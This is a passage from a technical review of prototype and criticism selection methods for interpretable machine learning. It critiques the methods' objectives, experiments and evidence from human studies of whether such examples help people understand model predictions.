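*SPOT* (Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra, 2021) replaces MMD with optimal transport, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. Each of the n data points starts with a mass of 1/n, and all of it has to move to the prototypes. The work is the mass multiplied by the distance it travels.

As in k-medoids, the cost keeps growing with distance, whereas a Gaussian kernel treats all faraway points alike. The user doesn't have to set a bandwidth but must still choose a suitable distance measure.

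SPOT lets the prototypes have any weights, so the cheapest plan sends each data point to its nearest prototype. A prototype's weight is then the share of the data that it receives. For 1, 6 and 12, the three methods give these weights:

| Prototype | MMD-critic | ProtoDash | SPOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.369 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.333 | 0.268 | 0.333 |
| 12 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

SPOT's weights are easier to explain, since a weight of 0.5 means that half the data are closer to that prototype than to any other. When the prototypes come from the dataset they represent, SPOT minimizes the average distance to the nearest prototype, which is also the objective of k-medoids, as the SPOT paper points out. SPOT offers new possibilities when the prototypes come from a different dataset.

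The objective is submodular for any measure of distance. A new prototype helps only the data points that are closer to it than to any existing prototype, and the number of such points can't grow as other prototypes are added. Greedy selection therefore has the full 63% guarantee, which *SPOT* presents as an advantage over ProtoDash.

However, this guarantee applies to a similarity score, which is a constant minus the distance. The constant must be at least the largest distance, which is 12 for the six points. With a constant of 12, the best three prototypes have an average distance of 0.5 and a score of 11.5. The guaranteed score for three prototypes is 63% of that, or 7.3, which is less than the 8.3 that the point at 6 scores alone.

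The *SPOT* experiments compared nearest-prototype classifiers on images of digits, letters and objects. On MNIST, the postal digits and ImageNet, greedy SPOT was more accurate than MMD-critic and ProtoDash for every number of prototypes tested, whether the target set was balanced or one class made up half of it. On ImageNet, greedy SPOT took 55 seconds, MMD-critic 711 and ProtoDash 911.

The test favours SPOT to some extent, because a nearest-prototype classifier depends on the distance to the nearest prototype and SPOT minimises that distance. SPOT is essentially k-medoids with access to the target set, and it did better than ProtoDash. Much of ProtoDash's earlier advantage over k-medoids on skewed digits may therefore have come from using the target set, rather than from MMD or the weights.

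Another experiment used images of ten kinds of object from four sources, including an online shop and a webcam. The methods chose prototypes from one source to classify images from another. Average accuracy over the 12 pairings of sources was 86.3% for greedy SPOT, 73.0% for MMD-critic and 72.1% for ProtoDash, so the weights gave ProtoDash no advantage over MMD-critic here.

SPOT took an extra step in this comparison, using the transport plan to move its prototypes towards the target images before classifying them. Moving MMD-critic's prototypes in the same way raised its accuracy to 77.4% and closed about a third of the gap. This step may help a classifier, but a moved prototype is a list of features rather than a real photograph, so people can't look at it.

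SPOT does not have its own definition of criticisms. For MNIST, the SPOT paper selects them with a witness function similar to the one in MMD-critic and describes the results as outliers for each digit.

### A return to equal weights

Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniPROT* that people find weighted prototypes hard to interpret and that minority classes often get low weights. They cite work on human perception for the first point but do not test it with people. Their method still uses optimal transport but requires every prototype to receive the same mass.

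This requirement makes selection harder because the objective is no longer submodular. Chanda and colleagues solve this problem by letting a partly built set of prototypes cover only part of the data. Each prototype in the set already has its final share of the mass. The reformulated objective is submodular and has the same best sets, so the 63% guarantee applies again.

Chanda and colleagues compared UniPROT with k-medoids on versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, in which some classes were rare in the target set. In one test, two of the ten digits each made up 5% of the target images. The prototypes came from a separate set with equal numbers of each class. UniPROT's prototypes led to higher average accuracy on the rare classes than those chosen by k-medoids. Chanda and colleagues also used UniPROT to choose training examples for language models, another example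 of data selection.

Equal weights do not always help a minority. With two prototypes in the beach and forest example, choosing one of each gives the forest prototype half the mass. Only a tenth of the photographs show forests, so the other four tenths must come from beaches. If both prototypes are beaches, only the forests' tenth has to move from one kind of scene to the other. UniPROT therefore picks two beaches, as MMD-critic does, while k-medoids picks one of each.

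The classes in this example have no internal variety. In real data, k-medoids can place most of the prototypes in a large, varied class, because each additional one there shortens the distance from many points to their nearest prototype. That may explain why UniPROT did better in the experiments.

### Finding both kinds of example on a graph

*MARGIN* differs more fundamentally from MMD-critic, because it scores each data point by comparing it with its neighbours rather than with a set of prototypes. If f(i) is the MMD between the data with and without point i, leaving out its neighbours in both cases, the score is

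score(i) = (f(i) − weighted average of f over the neighbours of i)².

In signal processing this is a high-pass filter, which removes gradual changes and keeps abrupt ones. The method treats points with high scores as criticisms and points with scores below a threshold as prototypes, which it ranks by f.

Both kinds of example therefore come from one calculation, and a point's score doesn't depend on how many prototypes the user wants to see. In MMD-critic, adding a third prototype can turn the best-represented points into the strongest criticisms, which can't happen in MARGIN. But MARGIN scores points individually and doesn't penalize redundancy, so two nearly identical images can both be prototypes.

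The comparison with MMD-critic used the postal digits and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Classifiers trained on MARGIN's prototypes were about as accurate as those trained on MMD-critic's, and MARGIN did better when neither method used the labels.

The paper's test of criticisms rewarded methods for finding outliers, and the scoring rule suggests that MARGIN would favour outliers as criticisms. In the example of 20 purple-tinted photographs among 1,000, the nearest neighbours of each purple photograph are other purple photographs with nearly the same value of f, so all 20 should have low scores and count as prototypes. A single strange photograph has ordinary ones as its neighbours, so its value of f is more likely to differ from theirs. When no prototype is purple, MMD-critic's witness function instead favours the purple photographs over the single strange one as criticisms.

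## From describing data to explaining a model's errors

MMD-critic uses only the data and a kernel, so two banks with the same customer records and kernel would get identical prototypes and criticisms even if one bank's model was accurate and the other's made random predictions. We can learn about a model from the examples only if the process uses that model, and the table shows three places where the model can be included.

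| Where the model enters | What the developer does | What the examples show |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Takes the measure of similarity from the model | Which data points the model treats alike |
| Predictions | Runs the model on the chosen examples | How the model handles typical and poorly represented points |
| Correctness | Presents correctly classified points as prototypes and misclassified points as criticisms | Where the model goes wrong |

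### Similarity taken from the model

The simplest way to measure similarity is with an embedding. In Xplique, the user names a layer of a trained network, and the software runs MMD-critic on the values in that layer. The choice of layer matters because two photographs can be far apart in one layer and close together in another. Early layers of an image network mostly respond to edges and colours, while the last ones respond to whatever separates the classes.

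*Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) uses gradients to measure similarity instead. A data point's gradient describes how to change the model's parameters to fit that point better. Two points count as similar if a small change in the parameters would affect the model's fit to both in the same way. The simplest version of this kernel multiplies the two gradients, and the paper shows that it includes an earlier method for finding influential training points as a special case.

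Unlike embeddings of the inputs, gradients depend on the labels. In logistic regression, a simple model for two classes, the gradient at a point with features x is (y − p)x, where y is the label, 0 or 1, and p is the predicted probability that the label is 1. If two copies of one photograph have different labels and p is 0.5, their embeddings are identical but their gradients are 0.5x and −0.5x, so the kernel gives them a negative similarity. A wrong label can therefore make an ordinary photograph stand out under this kernel.

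Similarity based on a random forest's final groups, or leaves, can hide unusual points. For example, a forest might consist of a single tree that splits the six points at 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 12 by whether they are above 4. One leaf then contains 0, 1 and 2, the other contains 6, 7 and 12, and the similarity is 1 within a leaf and 0 between leaves. With prototypes 1 and 6, every point has a mean similarity of 0.5 to both the data and the prototypes, so the witness function is 0 everywhere. The point at 12 is therefore not a criticism, although it is the strongest one under the Gaussian kernel.

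That result describes the tree accurately, which does treat 12 exactly like 6. But a developer who wants to know whether it *should* do so would never see that data point. One remedy is to run the selection twice, once with the model's similarity measure and once with an independent one. A point that is a criticism only under the independent measure differs from the prototypes in some way that the model ignores. Ignoring the difference may be harmless, for example if it is in the lighting of a photograph, or may cause an error.

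### Running the model on the chosen examples

The most direct check on a model has four steps:

1. Choose prototypes and criticisms from the data.
2. Train the model as usual.
3. Run the model on the chosen examples.
4. Look at which predictions are wrong and what those examples have in common.

This works with any model, because choosing the examples doesn't require access to it. It is best to choose them from data the model wasn't trained on, because a large network can memorize its training set and would then get every example in it right, however strange.

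The check can easily miss errors. Suppose 0 and 1 belong to class A and the other four points belong to class B. The one-split tree classifies the prototypes (1 and 6) and the criticism (12) correctly, so the check would not reveal its mistake at 2.

The error rate on the chosen examples does not estimate the model's accuracy either, because criticisms over-represent unusual cases. Weighted prototypes give a better idea of how much of the data an error may affect. A SPOT prototype with a weight of 0.333 represents a third of the data, so if the model misclassifies it, the developer knows to check that third next.

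### Typical or poorly represented, right or wrong

A model can be right or wrong on both prototypes and criticisms, which gives four possible combinations. The third row of the table at the start covers only two of them, because it follows a common reading of MMD-critic in which prototypes are the model's successes and criticisms are its failures. Here are all four for a model that identifies dog breeds.

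| | Correctly classified | Wrongly classified |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical** | A spaniel standing on grass; prediction "spaniel" | A spaniel standing on grass; prediction "setter" |
| **Poorly represented** | A spaniel in a pirate costume; prediction "spaniel" | A spaniel in a pirate costume; prediction "teddy bear" |

The interpretation based on correctness covers only the top-left and bottom-right cells of this table. Omitting the other two combinations would do no harm if they were rare, but they may not be.

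Typical examples can be hard for a model. *Aiding Large Language Models Using Clinical Scoresheets for Neurobehavioral Diagnostic Classification* (2025) tested whether language models could recognize conditions such as aphasia, autism and depression from transcripts. In one approach, the models generated code to classify the transcripts. This approach frequently misclassified some typical transcripts, which often showed characteristic features of the conditions. The researchers did not use MMD-critic to find these transcripts, but they belong at the top right of the table.

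*SAMOSA* gives examples for the bottom right. It reports that networks often misclassify atypical images with high confidence, shows this for ships in CIFAR-10, and illustrates the problem with a class that has many ferries and few kayaks. A developer who inspects only the predictions the model is unsure about would miss these errors, which is an argument for choosing examples by how well the data represent them.

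*SAMOSA* finds atypical images by training two networks on the same labelled data, without a kernel or prototypes. One network uses ordinary training and the other sharpness-aware minimization, a variant meant to make networks more robust. An image's score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two networks' class probabilities. The paper proves, for a simplified setting, that the networks have nearly the same error on typical data but differ noticeably on atypical data. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, high-scoring training images lay near the borders between classes for much of training. By the end, the high-scoring images were mostly isolated outliers with little effect on how well the network generalized.

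### Which mistakes should worry a developer most?

A mistake on a typical example is the most worrying, other things being equal, because the dataset holds many more examples like it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 photographs are typical and 100 are poorly represented. If the model misclassifies 2% of the typical photographs and 15% of the others, it makes 18 mistakes on the typical ones and 15 on the others. Most of the mistakes are on typical photographs, even though the error rate is more than seven times as high on the poorly represented ones.

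One misclassified prototype does not prove that a problem is widespread, however. If a model gets 95% of typical photographs right, and mistakes occur independently, there is a 64% chance that it gets at least one of 20 prototypes wrong. The developer should run the model on the prototype's nearest neighbours. If it misclassifies 2 of the nearest 50, the prototype was probably an isolated error, but if it misclassifies 40, the model fails on a common kind of photograph.

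One reasonable objection to ranking the errors this way is that a developer who has tested the model's accuracy would already know about a failure on a common kind of photograph, because it would lower the overall score. But a model that gets all 20 unusual photographs wrong in a test set of 1,000 loses only two percentage points. The developer is therefore more likely to have missed mistakes on criticisms, even if they matter less on average.

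Mistakes on poorly represented examples can also matter more. Some mistakes may do much more harm than others, and the mix of cases may change once people start using the model. If poorly represented photographs rise from 10% to 30% of the total and the error rates stay the same, then in every 1,000 photographs the model makes 45 mistakes on the poorly represented ones and 14 on the typical ones. A developer who expects such a shift should examine the criticisms first.

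Some apparent model errors are problems with the labels. In *A natural language model to automate scoring of autobiographical memories* (2024), researchers reviewed cases in which their model disagreed with the original human scorers, and in some of them the researchers' own scoring matched the model's. They suggest that the original scorers may have made mistakes through inattention or fatigue, or that research groups used slightly different scoring manuals. If the model's prediction for a typical example looks wrong, the label is worth checking first.

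### What a list of errors leaves out

An alternative is to skip prototypes and look only at errors, as *A data centric HitL framework for conducting a systematic error analysis* (2025) does for text datasets. It selects misclassified texts, focusing on labels that models often get wrong or confuse with one another and on texts that several models misclassify. People then inspect the texts for patterns that could explain the errors. This is a sensible way to find faults in a dataset, but it does not show how common each kind of example is in the data.

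Suppose a collection of 1,000 dog photographs has 600 ordinary spaniels, 12 spaniels in costumes and 388 other dogs. The model misclassifies 30 of the ordinary spaniels (5%), 10 of those in costumes (83%) and none of the other dogs. Three quarters of the errors are ordinary spaniels, so someone who saw only the errors might conclude that the model has trouble with spaniels in general, rather than mainly with those in costumes.

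A witness function can restore the comparison with the data by subtracting a point's average similarity to the whole dataset from its average similarity to the errors. For groups as uniform and distinct as the beaches and forests, the result is the share of the errors that come from the point's group minus that group's share of the data.

| Group | Share of the errors | Share of the data | Witness function |
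|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spaniels | 0.75 | 0.600 | 0.150 |
| Spaniels in costumes | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.238 |
| Other dogs | 0 | 0.388 | −0.388 |

The costumes now come first because errors are most over-represented among them. This use of the witness function is closer to Lloyd and Ghahramani's than to MMD-critic's, since it compares the data with a model's behavior.

Selecting criticisms by error also fails for a network that has memorized its training set. The network misclassifies no training points, so it would have no criticisms, even though the gaps in its training data would be as large as before.

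### Prototypes and critics in a random forest

Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest*, used one measure of similarity to find four kinds of example for the same forest. Prototypes and "critics", their word for criticisms, describe the whole dataset. The other two kinds explain the prediction for a single case:

- The counterfactual is, in this case, the most similar training point with a different label.
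- The semi-factual is the least similar training point with the same label. It might show that a bank would have rejected a loan applicant even with a somewhat higher income.

The similarity between a training point and another training point comes from the trees that did not use the first point in training. In each of those trees, the first point lands in a leaf, and the training points in that leaf share one unit of weight. The similarity is the average weight that the other point receives over those trees. If the training points vote for their own classes with these weights, the vote reproduces the forest's prediction, so this measure follows the model more faithfully than counting shared leaves.

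Yampolsky and colleagues chose the prototypes with k-medoids or with a method that finds dense groups within each class. They tested the prototypes in nearest-prototype classifiers on five datasets. With k-medoids, the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was 0.78 using the forest's proximity and 0.68 using ordinary distance. As critics, they chose the points where a witness function based on the proximities was highest.

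The table compares the two kinds of example. A point's outlier score is the size of its class divided by the sum of its squared proximities to the class, so points that have little in common with their class score high. Diversity is the average distance between examples of the same kind. The first four rows use k-medoids prototypes.

| Dataset | Outlier score, prototypes | Outlier score, critics | Diversity, prototypes | Diversity, critics |
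|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19.5 | 93.9 | 0.99 | 3.94 |
| Blood alcohol | 14.5 | 123.9 | 1.11 | 3.16 |
| German credit | 64.1 | 316.4 | 0.99 | 4.09 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 4.8 | 5.4 | 1.00 | 3.53 |
| Investment funds | 40 | 5,105 | 1.50 | 1.49 |

Yampolsky and colleagues conclude that the method distinguishes prototypes from critics well. The table supports this for the first three datasets. But for the digits, the outlier scores are nearly the same, and for the 4,002 investment funds, the critics are no more diverse than the prototypes.

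The method itself partly causes the high outlier scores. A point's proximities to the rest of the training data add up to 1, because each tree assigns a total weight of 1. If the published formula is applied as written, the first half of the witness function, the mean proximity to the data, is therefore 1/n for every point. This term no longer reflects density, so the critics are the points with the least proximity to the prototypes. A lone point and a member of a group of 200 have the same score if neither shares a leaf with a prototype, whereas MMD-critic's witness function would favour the group.

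A high outlier score doesn't imply a wrong prediction either. A forest can classify two points correctly and unanimously but give them very different scores. If one point's proximity is spread evenly over 100 members of its own class, the squared proximities add up to 0.01. If the other's is split evenly between two members, they add up to 0.5, so its outlier score is 50 times lower.

Yampolsky and colleagues describe critics as edge cases that the model has difficulty categorizing, but none of their measures for critics is an error rate. Comparing the forest's accuracy on critics with its accuracy on other held-out points would test this description directly.

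On the digits, two prototypes, one for each class, were enough for an F1 score of 0.997, and Yampolsky and colleagues suggest that critics may be unnecessary there. That is true if the aim is to imitate the forest, but a single prototype of a 4 can't show that some people write the digit with an open top and others with a closed one, even if the forest classifies both equally well.

*Alike Parts* also builds prototypes for random forests and adds an explanation of individual predictions. It finds the prototype most similar to a case and highlights the features that mattered to the forest's prediction for both. For one apple in a fruit quality dataset, these were size, sweetness and ripeness, out of seven features. For a patient in a diabetes dataset, ordinary prototype selection led to a prototype that shared only one important feature with the patient, glucose level. When the selection also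 considered feature importance, the patient and the prototype shared age and a measure of family history as well.

The paper tests its prototypes by fidelity, which is how often a nearest-prototype classifier agrees with the forest on new data. Fidelity is a better test of an explanation of the model than accuracy, because good prototypes should reproduce the forest's mistakes too. The results were mixed. On the fruit data, with one way of measuring feature importance, fidelity rose from 78.7% to 86.4% for one selection algorithm and fell from 78.7% to 61.1% for another. The overall improvement was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p ≈ 0.068). The method selects no criticisms, and the paper leaves it to future studies to test whether highlighted features help people.

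### Why ambiguous examples crowd out relevant ones

Someone who asks why a model made a particular prediction may want to see the training points that influenced it. Unusual examples cause a different problem here. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) found that the same few ambiguous examples tend to appear as explanations for many different predictions.

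They call these examples class outliers and define them as training points with high loss. The loss is the penalty for a model's prediction during training. A common choice is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. This loss is 0.01 when p = 0.99 and 3.0 when p = 0.05. Class outliers are often images that people also find hard to classify. Unlike an ordinary outlier, a class outlier can have many close neighbours. For example, an image of a typical spaniel mislabelled "fish" would have a high loss.

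Logistic regression shows why such points have so much influence. The size of a point's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the point's correct label. A point with p = 0.05 therefore has a gradient 95 times as large as an otherwise similar point with p = 0.99. A method that ranks training points by the size of their gradients will repeatedly return the points that the model fits worst.

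Nematov and colleagues compared four explanation methods on photographs of dogs and fish and on text messages, some of them spam. For the photographs, the training examples that appeared most often in explanations usually had high loss. These examples are useful to a developer looking for faults in the data. They are much less useful to someone who wants to know why the model classified a particular photograph as a fish, because the same puzzling pictures appear in the explanations of many other predictions.

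One of the four methods, relative influence, is meant to solve this by penalizing examples that affect the model as a whole. It did return more relevant examples. With five examples per explanation, their average similarity to the photograph being explained was 0.76, compared with 0.52 for ordinary influence functions.

But suppressing class outliers also made some explanations less faithful. Nematov and colleagues planted rules in the text messages, such as labelling French messages as spam, and checked that the model had learned them. A faithful explanation for a French message should include other French messages, whether they follow the rule or break it. On average, 80% of the examples from ordinary influence functions were relevant to the planted rule, but only 30% of those from relative influence were. Messages relevant to the rule often had high loss, so relative influence removed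 them. Nematov and colleagues conclude that class outliers should stay available as explanations for similarly ambiguous cases.

### Choosing ten documents out of thousands

Influence methods for language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because they rank every training document and a person can read only a few. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, tested ways to choose those few on three small language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. The researchers selected up to 25 of about 86,600 training documents to explain each of 1,000 outputs.

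Their score measures how well a weighted average of the selected documents' gradients reproduces the gradient of the output being explained. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A score of 0 decibels means the average does no better than a guess of zero, and every 10 decibels below that means an error ten times as large. The table gives some results for ten documents. The first four rows rank documents with an influence method called DataInf, and the last two with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that looks for shared words.

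| Selection | Score in decibels | Squared error compared with guessing zero |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential | −22.9 | About 190 times as large |
| Best coverage of the 100 most influential | −19.5 | About 90 times as large |
| Random | −2.6 | 1.8 times as large |
| Least influential | −0.1 | Almost the same |
| Most shared words | 22.2 | About 170 times smaller |
| Shared words and coverage | 30.0 | 1,000 times smaller |

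The most influential documents did far worse than random ones. Schoenegger and Roth's strategy chooses documents that are influential and similar to as many of the other influential documents as possible. Like k-medoids, its coverage term scores a selection by matching each candidate with its most similar selected document. This strategy avoids near-duplicates and improved the scores, but with gradient-based rankings the scores remained well below those of a random selection.

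Schoenegger and Roth argue that the least influential documents do well because they are the least likely to push the model away from its original output. A simpler explanation is that their gradients are probably small. Because the weights must add up to 1, the weighted average of the gradients is close to zero only if the gradients are tiny or cancel out. A score just below 0 decibels may mean only that the selected documents contribute almost nothing.

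To check the score, Schoenegger and Roth trained the models for one more step on each selection and measured whether the original output became more likely. The score had almost no correlation with this effect over all selections (0.09), but the correlation was 0.58 among selections that scored above 0 decibels. The score therefore seems informative for good selections, but differences between bad ones may mean little. The strong results for shared words suggest that plain similarity, the principle behind prototypes, can work better than estimated influence for this purpose, though the experiments did not involve readers.

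### Dogs, aeroplanes and concepts

The best-known use of MMD-critic on photographs is still the original one, on dog breeds in ImageNet, where Kim and colleagues found dogs in costumes among the criticisms. This finding is a reason to collect more photographs of dogs in costumes and measure how accurately the image network that produced the embeddings classifies them. It is not evidence that the network misclassifies such dogs.

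The missing test matters more in Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*. They ran MMD-critic on CIFAR-10, and many of the criticisms were aeroplanes on white backgrounds or with unusual shapes. They concluded that most aeroplanes in the dataset are passenger planes in the sky, which is a reasonable inference about the data. In the figure caption, they go further and say that the sky background is important for recognizing a plane.

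A network trained on such data might well rely on the sky, but the criticisms can't show that it does, because the network might instead have learned to recognize wings. To find out, a developer could replace the sky behind some aeroplanes with white and see whether the predictions change. The survey also classifies MMD-critic inconsistently, listing it as specific to one type of model in the table for tabular data and as suitable for any model in the table for images.

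*TraNCE* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses MMD-critic as part of a method that explains image networks through concepts, such as a particular part of an animal. A second network compresses the values in one of the image network's layers into a small number of concepts, 32 in the published examples. MMD-critic then finds training images to illustrate each concept. For photographs of two dogs, a Chihuahua and an Australian Kelpie, the explanation shows five prototypes for each concept, with the relevant regions highlighted.

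The evaluation of *TraNCE* measures how closely predictions based on the compressed concepts match the image network's original predictions. A close match shows that the concepts preserve the information the network needs, but not whether the five prototypes give a person the right idea of a concept. Criticisms might help with this. If all five prototypes show pointed ears on brown dogs, a viewer can't tell whether the concept is the ears or the colour. Including a white dog with pointed ears as a criticism would show that it's the ears.

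Prototypes can also be used to assess corrections to misclassified images. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to explain a model's mistakes on digits and doodles by editing the images. They found that the edits moved the images towards MMD-critic's prototypes of the contrasting class.

### Could criticisms have caught the "gorilla" error?

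In 2015, Google's photo app labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. One suggestion is that developers might have noticed the problem before release if they had reviewed a few thousand prototypes and criticisms together with the model's predictions. The examples might have shown that the dataset had too few people with dark skin, or one of the photographs might have had the offensive label. This conjecture is untested and depends on several conditions.

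The dataset must contain such photographs. MMD-critic can only choose from existing data, so if a group is missing, no criticism can show it, and the developers would have to notice the absence themselves.

The choice of similarity measure could also make the check fail. If the developers used the model's own embeddings, the photographs that the model confused with gorillas would probably lie close to photographs of real gorillas. A gorilla among the prototypes would then make these photographs look well represented, so they would not be chosen as criticisms. Embeddings from an independent network would be safer.

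Even if the examples include the right kind of photograph, the model may happen to classify it correctly. Suppose the model gives the offensive label to 5% of photographs of people with dark skin, and that its mistakes are independent. If ten of the chosen examples show such people, there is a 40% chance of seeing at least one mistake. Raising that chance to 95% would take 59 such examples. So once developers learn from a criticism that a group is poorly represented, they would do better to collect many more photographs of that group and test the model on them.

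## Whether prototypes and criticisms help people

Examples can help a person in at least three ways. Suppose a model that classifies dog breeds mislabels spaniels in costumes as "teddy bear", and a person sees a new photograph of a spaniel dressed as a pirate.

- If the person has learned what spaniels look like, they can tell which group the photograph belongs to.
- If they have learned how the model behaves, they can predict that it will answer "teddy bear".
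- If they have to decide whether to accept that answer, they need to notice that it is wrong.

Examples might help people classify things themselves, predict a model's answer, or judge whether that answer is right. Someone who can recognize every breed may still be unable to predict the model's answer, and someone who can predict it may not notice when it is wrong. Only one experiment with people seems to have tested MMD-critic's criticisms, and it measured the first ability. Later experiments measured the other two, but with different kinds of example.

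### The 2016 pilot

Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study for the paper that introduced MMD-critic. They report four participants, all men, in the paper but three in their slides. Each participant answered 21 questions, the first three for practice. Each question showed six groups of one kind of animal, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a random image from one of the groups. The participant had to name the right group as quickly and accurately as possible.

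Every participant saw the groups under four conditions, in an order designed to balance out the effects of practice. One condition showed all the images, 100 per species. The other three showed smaller sets of equal size, containing only prototypes, both prototypes and criticisms, or random images.

| What participants saw | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Minutes per question (standard deviation) |
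|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 (0.80) |
| Prototypes only | 75% (41) | 1.04 (0.28) |
| Random images | 55% (38) | 1.31 (0.59) |
| All images | 56% (33) | 1.86 (0.67) |

Guessing among six groups would be right about 17% of the time, so participants did far better than chance in every condition, though they may already have known some of the animals. They took the longest when they saw all the images, and did no better than with a small random set.

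The smaller sets were equal in size, so the criticisms replaced some prototypes, and their apparent advantage can't come from extra pictures. In a survey, participants also preferred prototypes with criticisms to random images and to all the images. One wrote that criticisms made it "easier to locate the defining features of the cluster".

### How strong is this evidence?

Participants gave about two more correct answers with prototypes and criticisms than with prototypes alone. Four participants each answered 18 scored questions, which makes 72 answers, or about 18 per condition, so a difference of 12.5 percentage points is 2.25 answers. If participants got 16 of 18 right in one condition and 14 of 18 in the other, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.66, so a gap of this size would be common even if criticisms made no difference.

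The advantage over random images is more convincing but still uncertain, since 16 right answers compared with 10 give a p-value of 0.06. A study would need about 150 independent answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in accuracy from 75% to 87.5%.

The standard deviations are also large. If the 41-point figure was calculated across four participants, the 75% average has a standard error of about 20 points, which is more than the gap between the two conditions.

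Criticisms also slowed people down. Kim and colleagues define a method as interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. Participants were more accurate when they saw criticisms as well as prototypes, but less efficient, giving about 0.64 correct answers per minute compared with 0.72 for prototypes alone. Some of the extra accuracy may come from looking at the images for longer.

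A NIPS referee of Kim and colleagues' paper pointed out that the study had no control using prototypes with randomly chosen criticisms, and participants might have done just as well with those. Such a mixture would also show what is typical and some of the variety in each group. The pilot tested random images only on their own, so its results can't separate the benefit of MMD-critic's criticisms from that of variety in general.

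The same referee nevertheless thought the paper had "certainly shown" that both people and computers do better with criticisms than with prototypes alone. The pilot was too small to show this for people, and the computer test on digits used only prototypes.

Finally, participants in the pilot had to name the group that an image belonged to, not predict a model's output. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) nonetheless interprets the pilot as a test of how well people predict a model's predictions, with a nearest-neighbour classifier linking the data to those predictions. The correct group matches a classifier's prediction only when the classifier is right, so the pilot could not show whether people would have anticipated its mistakes.

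Kim and colleagues called the results preliminary and planned a larger study, but none appears to have followed by late 2026. In 2025, *SAMOSA* still relied on the pilot to argue that criticisms are valuable.

### Predicting a model's answers

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, asked 125 people to predict the output of a network that recognizes scenes such as bedrooms. For each of ten images, participants guessed which of four scenes the network had predicted. One group saw ten example images that the network had assigned to each of the scenes. Three other groups saw explanations that combined 8, 16 or 32 weighted concepts, such as "bed" and "sofa".

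Participants were nearly as accurate with examples (60.0%) as with concepts (63.2% to 64.8%), while guessing would give 25%. They were also faster with examples, taking 11.6 seconds per image compared with 17.4 to 46.2 seconds with concepts.

The comparison somewhat favours concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which the concept explanation led to the network's actual prediction. They also calculated the concept groups' accuracy from the concepts participants spotted in each image, not from the scene they picked.

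Every participant in the experiment received an explanation, so the 60% is hard to interpret. Whenever the network was right, a participant could succeed by recognizing the scene, without learning anything about the network. Asking people to predict a model's mistakes is a better test of whether they understand it.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) included such a test in an experiment with 274 people. An AI identified birds, and participants had to work out what it would suggest for four new images. Some saw the two training images most similar to the new one, some saw a map of the pixels that mattered most, some saw both, and a control group saw no explanation.

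Similar images helped people when the images matched the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and both similar images showed the species it suggested, people who saw them were 33.6 percentage points more accurate than people who saw only a pixel map. When the AI was right but only one of the images showed the suggested species, people who saw them were 29.1 points less accurate than the pixel-map group.

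Participants may be able to do this task with little understanding of the AI. If both neighbours show a sparrow, a participant can guess that the AI's answer is "sparrow" without knowing why the AI gave it. Casolin and colleagues themselves question whether the test measures how well people understood the AI.

### Examples that make mistakes look better

People can know what a model will answer without knowing whether to believe it. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that example-based explanations are persuasive and often make people rely more on an AI's predictions, even when they are wrong.

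Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, found a mild form of this effect in two experiments, with 165 and 184 participants. People saw handwritten digits with the labels a neural network had given them, and rated how correct each label was from 1 to 5. One group also saw each digit's three nearest neighbours in the training data. The other group saw three unrelated digits instead, so that both groups saw the same number of images.

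In the first experiment, the network's mistakes received an average rating of 1.82 with neighbours and 1.62 without. In the second, the ratings were 1.40 and 1.24. Neighbours made no reliable difference to the ratings of correct labels.

One published example suggests why. The network had read a 6 as a 0, and the neighbours were zeros that looked like sixes, which made the mistake easier to understand. The ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale, so participants still recognized most mistakes as mistakes. A more lenient rating may be appropriate if the examples show that a mistake was understandable. It would be harmful if people accepted answers they would otherwise have rejected, but the experiments didn't ask them to accept or reject anything.

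The network's error rate had a much larger effect on the ratings. In the first experiment, the average rating of a mistake was 1.23 when 3% of the labels were wrong and 1.99 when 60% were. Participants' overall trust in the network fell as errors became more common, but the neighbours did not affect it.

Casolin and colleagues measured acceptance directly in another part of their bird experiment. Participants identified a bird, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right about 7 of the 12 images. The first column of numbers shows how often people who started with a wrong answer switched to a correct suggestion. The second shows how often people who started with the right answer kept it when the AI was wrong.

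| Explanation | Switched to a correct suggestion | Kept the right answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Pixel map | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Two neighbours | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

Neighbours seem to have drawn people towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Casolin and colleagues pooled the two groups that saw neighbours and found that these participants kept their right answers significantly less often than those who saw no explanation. The pooled group also switched to correct suggestions more often, but this difference was significant only when compared with the pixel-map group, or with the pixel-map and no-explanation groups combined. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points with two neighbours and by 7.2 points without any explanation, so the neighbours did not help overall.

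### Examples that expose mistakes

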